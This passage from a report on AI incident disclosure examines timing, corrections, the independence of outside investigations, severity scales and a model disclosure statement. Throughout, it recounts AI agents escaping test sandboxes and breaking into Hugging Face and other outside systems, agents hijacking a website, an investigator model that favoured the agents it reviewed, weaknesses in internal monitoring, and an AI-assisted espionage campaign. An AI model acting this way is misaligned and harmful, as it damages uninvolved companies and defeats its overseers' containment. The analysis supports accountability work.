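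A developer can make its first public statement before it knows who was responsible, as Hugging Face did when it published its notice three days after cutting off the attack. But if the count starts at detection, a developer that doesn't look for incidents never starts it. The full report should therefore give all seven dates, so that readers can see whether detection was slow even when the announcement was fast.

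A schedule also fails if nobody decides that an event is an incident. Outsiders had already published the story when OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hijacked the German website, where they left about 18,000 posts. OpenAI explained, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. A simple rule would have covered this case: the count starts whenever a model acts on an outsider's systems without permission, even if the event doesn't look like a security breach.

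Corrections need a fixed form too. Suppose that Corvane had first announced that its model copied half of the retailer's customer list. A good correction might read:

> **Corrected on 2 April.** On 10 March we wrote that our model copied about half of the retailer's customer list. It copied the whole list. We had counted only one of two files, and we found the second on 31 March. The retailer is writing today to the customers we missed.

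### Do repeated updates look like concealment?

OpenAI published five accounts of the breach in just over five weeks, and most of them made the company look worse. Readers could reasonably suspect that OpenAI was admitting only what others were about to discover. A company's lawyers might conclude that one complete report, issued late, would do less damage.

The suspicion about OpenAI had some basis, because its staff had known about the 27 June alarm from the start but the public learned of it 60 days later. Anthropic, by contrast, revised its account of the cause based on experiments its researchers ran after the first post. To outsiders, both companies seem to be changing their story. Readers can tell the two cases apart if each update says when the company learned the new fact. A dishonest company could give a false date, but employees, victims or investigators might later contradict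 it, so a date is more credible than a general assurance of openness.

Keeping promises about dates matters for the same reason. On 30 July Anthropic promised to release one of its transcripts "within the next week", but on 9 September it was still presenting that release as new. It could easily have published a short note in August explaining the delay.

Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little harm to trust, at least when the admission is precise. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, reports five experiments in which giving a numerical range lowered people's trust only slightly, while a vaguer verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it more. None of the experiments concerned a company describing its own failure, so a distrusted AI developer could lose more trust.

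By late July, journalists were already quoting unnamed sources about how long OpenAI had taken to notice the attack. If OpenAI had stayed silent for a month while waiting to publish a single report, it would still have faced suspicion, and the public would have learned about the attack from those sources.

The more serious weakness of staged disclosure is that many people read only the first instalment. A developer can reduce this problem by sending each important correction to the journalists who covered the original statement. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, its story on Anthropic's July post, because the models had not "escaped" their test environment. It changed the story itself and added a note giving the real cause, a misunderstanding that had left the environment connected to the internet, so people who open the article now read the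 correct version first.

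## What makes an outside investigation credible?

Even if a developer dates every finding and corrects every mistake, readers must still take its word for most of what happened. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI held the models and the transcripts of its agents' work, and it employed the people who had run the test. Nobody else could check its account properly unless OpenAI gave them access.

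An **independent investigation** is an inquiry by people outside the company, in which the company does not control the scope, the investigators' access or the wording of the report. METR and Redwood Research called their report on the breach "independent" in its title, but OpenAI had a good deal of control over all three. Their inquiry was still useful. An investigator can be independent in some of these ways and not in others.

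### Six questions about independence

1. Who chooses the scope? Investigators who may examine only what a model did can't report what its managers did.
2. Who controls access to the evidence? A company that selects the documents may leave out the worst ones, even by accident.
3. Who can delete or edit the text?
4. Who pays?
5. Who may speak afterwards, and about what?
6. Does the investigator depend on future invitations?

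People tend to ask about money first. The investigators at OpenAI took no payment, which is reassuring, but the scope of their investigation and the access they had affected their findings much more.

### The terms at OpenAI

The investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which could have shifted blame onto the test's design. But the answer also reflected badly on OpenAI, because it had given its agents impossible tasks.

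Wijk and colleagues list what the agreement left out. They could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The alarm that staff misjudged on 27 June fell within that period, but the investigation did not cover staff conduct.

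These limits affected what the investigators could say about the cause. One researcher pointed out that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. The investigators could not pursue this promising lead because it was out of scope.

Access improved as the work went on. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises, then invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data, for six days in all. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this set for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent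 that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Outsiders can use this method whenever a company selects the records, provided they have a second source to compare them with. Here the second source, the message board, also came from OpenAI, though its 1.2 million entries would have been hard to doctor consistently.

The team could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had written, but they couldn't change the circumstances to see whether the agents would behave differently. Anthropic's researchers ran this kind of test with Mythos 5, and the results helped overturn the company's first account of the cause.

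There was also too much material for any team to read unaided in six days. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol is an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. It often favored the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. The investigators didn't catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

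OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. To protect readers, the investigators stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. One note marks where OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. The statement covers only redactions, so it doesn't help readers tell whether any sentences were softened.

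The last two questions have fairly encouraging answers. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony on the incident to the US Senate on 30 September, so the agreement did not stop METR from discussing it in public. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Their awkward findings in August had evidently not ended the relationship with OpenAI. But OpenAI could have ended it, and investigators who hope to return have a reason to soften their criticism.

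### Did the inquiry set a good precedent?

Critics thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Some said no other industry would call the inquiry independent, since OpenAI could remove text, withdraw its help or decline to invite anyone next time. In their view, OpenAI got good publicity from an outside investigation without risking a thorough one.

Wijk and colleagues described the exercise as "an excellent precedent". They started while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way and received more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted. Four weeks after agreeing the terms, they published an account of the agents' motive that differed from OpenAI's. This disagreement is the best evidence in their favour, because a company using its powers to protect its own account would probably have fought the finding.

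However, the most embarrassing subject for OpenAI was its staff's handling of the early warnings, not the agents' motive. To learn about that handling, the public had to rely on OpenAI's own report. The investigators did not see the report before publication or check its claims, but readers who heard that outsiders had investigated "the incident" could easily have assumed that they had done both.

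METR had asked for a much broader investigation in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let investigators run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR accepted that this might take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was a narrower inquiry of this kind, and it is a good precedent only for a first inquiry.

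### A contractor and a board committee

CrowdStrike, the security company checking OpenAI's findings, has skills that METR lacks, such as tracing an intruder through server records. It can confirm dates, affected systems and stolen credentials. But a company normally hires such a firm, defines its task and owns the report. If OpenAI wrote "CrowdStrike validated our findings," readers could therefore conclude that the listed findings were probably accurate, but they could not judge whether the list was complete unless CrowdStrike itself published its instructions and conclusions.

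OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024. A board committee may be the best placed to fix a problem, because it can ask for documents that outsiders would not see, question executives and press for changes. It is much less useful as a source of evidence about what happened, because its members help govern the company they are checking and the company decides how much of their work to publish. A statement such as "our board reviewed the incident" is therefore weak evidence about the incident, though it does show who is now responsible for the response.

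### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic offered broader terms for its own incidents. The agreement it announced on 9 September allowed METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees to give METR confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended by mutual consent. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, which is welcome, but an extension still required Anthropic's consent.

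Anthropic found its fourth case while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR's inquiry began. Companies can search their own files more carefully when they expect an outsider to read them. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the four cases, although the list leaves out some of its other reports. Until METR publishes, readers should treat Anthropic's account of the four cases as the company's own.

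METR did publish other work on Anthropic that autumn, and it shows how much the terms of an outside review can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on an internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but did neither.

A larger project examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that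 the material could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Because the evidence is missing from that assessment, readers have to trust METR's judgment, but at least they know they are doing so. Without the right to mention redactions, METR would have had to either publish a conclusion that looked better supported than it was or publish nothing.

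The evaluators could also disagree with Anthropic, their host. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded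 evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

The objection about revocable access is hard to answer. METR's ties to Anthropic are also a problem, but they are hard to avoid while so few people understand these models. METR's published disagreement is some evidence that it can be candid about a company it knows well, but not that it could make Anthropic do anything.

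Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, has a different worry about relying on evaluators. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with agreed standards, but an AI evaluator often has no such standard to apply. Even an evaluator with complete freedom would therefore be giving an expert opinion, and other experts would need to see the evidence to challenge it.

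### How the United States investigates transport accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates air accidents and major accidents on railways, roads and water. It cannot fine anyone or write safety rules. It can enter an accident site, inspect records and equipment, and issue subpoenas, so an airline cannot keep it out or limit its questions.

The Board gets technical expertise through its **party system**. It invites organisations with relevant knowledge, such as the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union, to lend it technical staff, who work under its direction. It excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties may propose conclusions, but the Board writes the report. A manufacturer's engineers have an interest in the result, so the system depends on having several parties with conflicting interests and an investigator who can overrule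 them.

Parties to an NTSB investigation may not release information from it without the agency's approval. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in California after Tesla published details about the crash, although Tesla said it had withdrawn. The agency objected that incomplete information leads people to wrong conclusions about the cause. A similar rule would have kept OpenAI from explaining in July, when it knew least, why its agents acted as they did.

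But copying the rule exactly could do harm. Strictly barring OpenAI from commenting might have delayed Anthropic's search of its own records by weeks. An AI version of the rule should leave judgments about the cause to the investigators but allow other comments.

The National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days, which gives facts but doesn't name a cause. The final report, which does, often takes one to two years. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber in Arizona killed a pedestrian, the first such death. The Board reported in May that the car's sensors had detected the woman about six seconds before the crash, and that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. In November 2019, it found that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. It also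 blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and poor supervision of its drivers, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A company is unlikely to invite an outside investigator to reach such conclusions about its own management and its regulator.

Federal law also prohibits plaintiffs from using the Board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The same protection would reduce AI developers' fear of lawsuits without hiding the findings from the public.

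### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2022, the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to review cyberattacks, with members from government and private companies. The Board had no power to demand documents or testimony, so it depended on cooperation. Some of its members also worked for technology companies that might compete with the one under review.

Microsoft cooperated voluntarily with the US Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry into the 2023 email intrusion, and the Board concluded that a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft had let the hackers succeed. Microsoft may have been reluctant to refuse because it sells a lot of software to the government. A small company with no federal contracts might have felt freer to say no.

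The Board was less independent of the government that created it. The presidential order establishing it required it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, which had also exposed failings in federal agencies, but it reviewed a flaw in widely used software instead. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Developers had no part in that decision, so the six questions need to cover governments as well as companies. The NTSB has more protection because it was established by statute, but President Trump still removed one of its members in May 2025.

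No US agency appears to investigate AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates transportation accidents. Prosecutors can compel evidence, as California's attorney general has done with OpenAI, but they look for broken laws and need not publish what they learn.

### Annual audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any US state. This answers one objection to METR's position, because these developers will no longer be able to go without an outside examiner.

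An audit differs from an incident investigation because auditors usually test whether a company has the procedures it claims to have and follows them. Before the Hugging Face breach, a good auditor might have noticed that OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning and was not using it on these tests. But the audit would not have established why the agents attacked, and a yearly audit would come too late to help the victims.

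Auditors can also have a financial conflict of interest when audits are mandatory. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and by creating a body to inspect them. An AI auditor that also sold safety testing to the developer it audited would have the same conflict of interest as Andersen.

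### How much a reader can believe

| Who has checked the account | What a reader can reasonably accept | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the developer | Facts that a victim or another witness could contradict | Causes, earlier warnings and the number of other cases |
| A contractor, with the developer announcing the result | The particular technical findings it confirmed | Whether the developer asked about everything important |
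| Outside researchers who publish their own report and its limits | Their answers to the questions asked, as confidently as they state them | Everything out of scope, and the effect of the company's edits |
| An annual auditor | Whether the company generally follows its procedures | What happened in a particular incident |
| A public body with legal powers | What happened and why, including the part managers played | The body's competence and its freedom from political pressure |

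If Corvane hired a contractor to check its statement that its model had used an open network connection in 3 of 2,000 runs, the contractor could confirm both numbers. Outside researchers could also determine whether the model had recognised the retailer's customer list as real. But probably only an investigator who was free to choose the questions would ask whether the technician had left connections open before, and whether a manager had known.

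More independent investigations usually take longer. The OpenAI inquiry took four weeks and the Uber inquiry took twenty months. An AI developer might replace a model several times in twenty months, so a preliminary report is even more valuable for AI than for aviation, and investigators should publish one without waiting to understand the cause.

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, but they can also use it as an excuse. Each outside team that holds a developer's secrets is another target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A fair agreement would let the developer remove trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but not material that is merely embarrassing. Someone other than the developer would settle disputes,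 and the investigators could always describe the kind of evidence that was missing.

The shortage of experts will probably last longest. Most people who can interpret a frontier model's behaviour work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to work with one. The NTSB has the same problem with aircraft engineers and uses them anyway, under its own direction. An AI investigator could borrow engineers from the company involved and from its rivals, but only if it had the authority to overrule them and to keep working after the company wanted it to stop.

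## How much detail should a disclosure give, and in what form?

For the first few weeks, readers usually have only the developer's own account, though outside investigators may eventually publish what it left out. Even a true account can be useless to the people who most need it if it gives too little detail.

### A report that defenders could not use

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a spying operation that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, banned the accounts and confirmed a few successful break-ins.

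Security specialists wanted indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the digital fingerprints of its software. Other organisations can search their own systems for these traces to check whether the same attacker has broken in (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). Anthropic published none. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," the security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote, quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that nobody outside the company knew how often people had stepped in or where the model had failed.

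Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to give them to the public. Private sharing is a sensible way to reach large companies quickly, but it doesn't help a small organisation without such an agreement, and Anthropic could warn only the victims it knew about.

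Anthropic wrote that AI had carried out 80–90% of the "tactical" work, which sounds to a general reader like nearly the whole attack. But Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. A reader could accept the percentage and still misjudge how much skill the attackers had needed. In a shorter summary published with the report, Anthropic also wrote at first that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". It corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a much slower rate.

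More pages would not have solved these problems. The full report ran to 13 pages, but it mostly repeated the summary at greater length, and The Stack pointed out that Anthropic had not named any of the hacking tools involved. A disclosure needs a short page for the public, a technical annex for specialists, and a private notice for defenders containing whatever is too dangerous to publish. Anthropic later moved in this direction with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which names malware, online aliases and a web domain, and has a section for indicators of compromise.

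### The questions a reader needs answered

After the Hugging Face breach, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper asked a set of questions that Arnold and Llerena summarise as asking how impressive or concerning the event was. The table compares his questions with what OpenAI published on 21 July.

| Casper's question | What the answer would help a reader judge | OpenAI's answer on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
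| How strong was the containment? | Whether the escape shows a skilled model or a weak sandbox | Partial: "highly isolated", with few details |
| What did the developer tell the models to do, and what incentives did they have? | Whether the same behaviour is likely elsewhere | Partial: the purpose of the test, but not the instructions |
| How did the models differ from public ones? | Whether people who use the public models should worry | Partial: fewer refusals and no filters, and one model was unreleased |
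| How hard was it to stop them? | Whether people could have lost control for longer | None, beyond crediting Hugging Face with stopping them |

The second question matters most for predicting what models will do. If the instructions pushed the models to win by any means, a developer might prevent a repeat by rewriting those instructions, but the problem is harder to fix if the instructions were ordinary.

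Casper's list covers severity and cause well, but a public disclosure also needs dates, a denominator, advice to readers, a list of what the developer doesn't know, and the name of anyone who has checked the account. The developer should put this information in one place, even if someone else has already published it. Forlini reported that the security company Penligent said OpenAI had not disclosed whether the attack had altered the models and software that Hugging Face distributes. Hugging Face had reported on 16 July that it had verified its software packages as clean and found no tampering with public models. OpenAI linked to that notice but didn't repeat the finding, so people who read only OpenAI's post missed one of the most reassuring facts.

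### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's July post reported six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents, which is one per 47,002 runs.

Both figures describe tests in which Anthropic had told Claude to attack something and had turned off its usual filters, so neither measures the risk to the public. The runs that went wrong each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. The 1-in-23,500 chance of Claude breaking into a company does not apply to someone who asks it to plan a holiday, for example.

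The risk to companies depends on how many tests developers run as well as on the rate. At one bad run in 23,500, a developer that ran 1,000 such tests a year would expect one bad run about every 23 years, while a developer that ran a million would expect about 43 a year.

The rate may be far too low for the tests that mattered most, which were those with a live internet connection. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude *could* have reached the internet, but did not say how many had a live connection. If only 2,000 did (a hypothetical figure), the rate among them would be one in 333.

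The fourth case brought the count to seven runs. The seventh run came from outside the original search, so "7 in 141,006" would be wrong. Dividing by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search gives about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold even though the number of known cases rose, because the wider search included a great deal of work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic did not publish that rate, but a company that wanted to look safe could have published it using only accurate numbers.

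The denominator of an incident rate is informative only if it counts situations in which the incident could have happened. A developer could write: "Seven runs broke into real systems. All seven were hacking tests that had an internet connection by mistake. We have found [number] such tests in total, and we are still looking for others."

### Severity scales

A rating can tell readers how serious an event is before they understand the details. The best-known example is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7. International experts developed it in 1990 to explain nuclear events to the public. According to the IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), a rating depends on the effect on people and the environment, the damage to the barriers that hold radiation in, and the loss of backup protections.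 An event that harms nobody can reach Level 3 through the loss of backup protections alone, so the scale can register a near miss.

The scale had its hardest test after an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Japanese authorities first rated the accident Level 4, according to Albright and Walrond's *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. On 18 March they rated three reactors separately, each at Level 5. On 12 April, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), they rated the three together as one event, at Level 7, the same as Chernobyl, although they estimated that it had released only about a tenth as much radioactive material.

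Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the last increase in Fukushima's rating to new radiation data, not a change at the plant. But according to the American Nuclear Society's *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?*, the increase raised questions about whether the accident was getting worse and whether it was now as dangerous as Chernobyl. These questions were natural, because the rating had risen and the scale had no higher level to separate the two accidents.

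The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, later considered what the authorities could have announced in the first days, when the evidence was consistent with anything from Level 3 to Level 7. It suggested "at least Level 3", with a promise of a fuller rating. It also advised authorities to explain whether a new rating reflects a change in the accident or better information, and warned that frequent changes can make officials look as though they don't understand the situation. This advice is based on officials' experience, and the IAEA did not test the wording on readers.

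Existing AI scales are less suitable for public disclosures. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harm from 1 to 5. A similar scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves the top level for outcomes such as more than a million deaths. A scale that leaves room for such disasters will place most real incidents near the bottom. When *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated incidents involving self-driving vehicles, 96% fell into the two lowest levels, so the ratings hardly distinguished one incident from another.

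The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes another scale, with five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The Hugging Face breach began in a controlled test and ended inside another company's working systems, so it doesn't fit neatly into either level.

Automatic labels can introduce new mistakes. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), a machine-written database entry, classed the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, a doubtful label for a site that hosts AI models. A later entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), described models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together as having attacked outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". A reader could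 easily conclude that all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face.

Until developers agree on a scale, they can borrow the idea of rating separate aspects of an event and describe each in words:

| Incident | Harm to outsiders | Limits crossed | What prevented worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Some internal data and credentials exposed | Models left their sandbox and attacked a company | Hugging Face detected and stopped them |
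| The AI Security Institute's most serious case | None found | An agent targeted a real software project | A human maintainer refused the code |
| Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test | None; the people were fictional | None outside the test | Nothing real was at stake |

Scoring each incident with a single number would mean ranking the second against the first, and people could reasonably disagree about the order. Readers can see from the descriptions that the software project escaped harm because one person was paying attention.

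### Uncertainty in words and numbers

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, asked people in 24 countries what probability they thought such terms meant when used in a sentence. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. They were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range as well as the word.

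The espionage report shows how much the stated confidence in a single claim can vary. In the full report, Anthropic stated as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. In the summary, it assessed this "with high confidence". MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, calls the group's link to China "likely" in its public catalogue of attacks. Klein told CyberScoop that the reasons for the claim included the attackers' choice of targets, their office hours and their apparent break on a Chinese holiday. Including those reasons in the report would have let readers judge the claim for themselves.

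Numbers work best for things a developer can count or estimate. "Between 40 and 60 accounts" is better than "a limited number of accounts", and the experiments on trust described earlier suggest that giving a range loses a company little trust. A percentage would be too precise for a question such as why a model acted as it did. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that "all evidence suggests" its models were focused on finding a solution to the test. The outside investigators later reached a different conclusion, and "90% likely" would have been no better. OpenAI could have described the evidence without drawing a conclusion from it: "The models searched for the test's answers. We don't yet know whether that was their main aim."

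### Headlines and blame

Many people read only the headline, and it also affects those who read on. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people the same articles under different headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the past year but fallen by much more over a decade. People better remembered whichever trend the headline mentioned. With opinion articles, such as one on genetically modified food, a misleading headline also led people to worse conclusions, even though the article contained the evidence to correct them.

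Journalists covering the Hugging Face breach chose very different headlines. Fatimah wrote that OpenAI's model "went rogue". Axios wrote that "one of its models" had caused the breach, which is calmer but gets the number wrong, since OpenAI had said there were several. Willison (2026) called the attack "accidental" in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. That is fair if it means OpenAI did not intend the attack, but a reader might also take it to mean that nobody could have prevented it. OpenAI's own headline, about partnering to address a security incident, didn't describe the event, so journalists had to supply a description.

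"The model went rogue" makes the model the culprit and leaves out the people who built and ran the test. "We failed to contain it" puts the blame on the company but omits that the models attacked a business that had nothing to do with the test. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability*, found that small differences in wording like these affect how people assign blame. Some participants read that a performer "tore the bodice" of a singer's costume during a televised performance, while others read that "the bodice tore". Those who read the first version blamed the other performer more and set higher fines, even when they had watched the video. The study concerned a human culprit, so it only suggests how wording might affect blame when the culprit is an AI model.

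OpenAI also changed its adjective. In July it used "hyperfocused", which suggests that the models were too devoted to their task. In August it called their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which suggests that they had departed from the task. A disclosure can describe both failures plainly without either word: "Our models attacked a company that was not part of the test, and our safeguards did not stop them."

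### A model disclosure for 21 July

The draft below relies on facts that OpenAI or Hugging Face had published by 21 July 2026. The two notes that begin "OpenAI to add" mark facts that the company could have supplied. The commitments to future work are suggestions.

> **OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test**
>
> *First statement, 21 July 2026. Next update: 4 August, or sooner if anyone needs to act.*
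>
> **What happened.** We were testing how well several of our AI models can hack. They got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was not part of the test. It detected the intrusion and stopped it. *OpenAI to add: the dates, and when and how it learned that its models were responsible.*
>
> **How serious it is.** We consider this serious. The models reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials, such as access keys. Hugging Face has checked its software packages and found them clean. It is still checking whether the intrusion affected customers' data, so our assessment may change.
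>
> **Why it happened.** The models attacked a company outside the test, and our test environment failed to contain them. We had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on sale with those safeguards on. Another is more capable and unreleased. The models appear to have been looking for the test's answers, but we have not established why they went so far.
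>
> **How often this happens.** We don't know yet. We will search our other tests and publish how many we searched and what we found. *OpenAI to add: the number of runs involved, and any earlier warnings or similar events.*
>
> **What you should do.** If you have a Hugging Face account, replace your access tokens and check its recent activity. If you don't have an account, you don't need to do anything.
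>
> **What we are doing.** We have tightened the controls on our test systems, which will slow our research. We have reported a software flaw to the software's maker and will give details once there is a fix.
>
> **Who has checked this.** Hugging Face has published its own account of the intrusion. No outside investigator has yet published a review of our account.

The note about earlier warnings is the more important of the two, because some of OpenAI's staff already knew about the 27 June alarm. If the company had left the note out, or written that it was "looking into" earlier warnings, the whole statement would have been a half-truth.

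The table explains the other choices.

| Choice in the draft | What OpenAI published on 21 July | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The headline names the attacker and the victim | "Partner to address security incident" | A journalist can copy it, and it is accurate on its own |
| "Serious", with the facts behind it | "Unprecedented cyber incident" | "Unprecedented" could refer to damage, skill or novelty |
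| Only Hugging Face gets credit for detecting the intrusion | Credit for both companies | Readers would otherwise think OpenAI caught the attack |
| Two failures, one by the models and one by the company | An account of the attack mostly about the models | Readers need both to understand the cause |
| The models' motive is an open question | "All evidence suggests" one motive | An early mistake about motive is hard to correct |
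| "We don't know yet" how often this happens | No estimate | Readers may take silence to mean "never" or "all the time" |
| Advice for account holders and for everyone else | No advice for Hugging Face's users | Some people need to act, and most don't |
| No test scores or praise | A chart of hacking ability and a friendly quotation | Promotion makes an admission look like an advertisement |

### Testing the draft on readers

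European Union law already requires drug companies to do something similar by consulting patients about the leaflets in medicine packets. Under the European Commission's guideline, a leaflet passes if 90% of the people in the test can find each piece of information and 90% of those understand it, so about 16 out of 20 people must both find and understand each piece.

A developer could use the same standard with questions based on the five points of correct reading:

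1. What did the models do, and to whom?
2. What harm do we know about, and what is still uncertain?
3. What did the models do wrong, and what did the company do wrong?
4. How often do such things happen, according to the statement?
5. A friend has a Hugging Face account. What should she do?

People should answer in their own words, because multiple-choice options give hints. The correct answer to the fourth question is that OpenAI doesn't know, so "hardly ever" is as bad a misreading as "constantly". The testers should record whether each wrong answer is too alarmed or too dismissive, because a new sentence can reduce alarm but mislead more readers into thinking that nothing happened.

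One group should see only the headline and the first paragraph, since that is all many people will read. The testers should not ask whether readers like or trust the developer, because the developer would then be tempted to keep the version that made it look best.

OpenAI published its statement a day after learning that its models were responsible, which left little time for a test, and showing a draft to strangers could have leaked the news. A developer can do most of its testing in advance by using its disclosure template to describe an invented incident. If 200 people read each of two versions, a difference of about ten percentage points in the share who understand correctly is usually large enough to rule out chance. With 50 readers each, the difference must be nearly 20 points. Before publishing a real disclosure, the developer could show the draft to 20 employees from departments such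 as catering or accounts, who are bound by confidentiality and know little about AI safety. They may be kinder to their employer than outsiders would be, so the developer should repeat the test with the public after publication and fix any sentence that people still misread.

### Objections to giving this much detail

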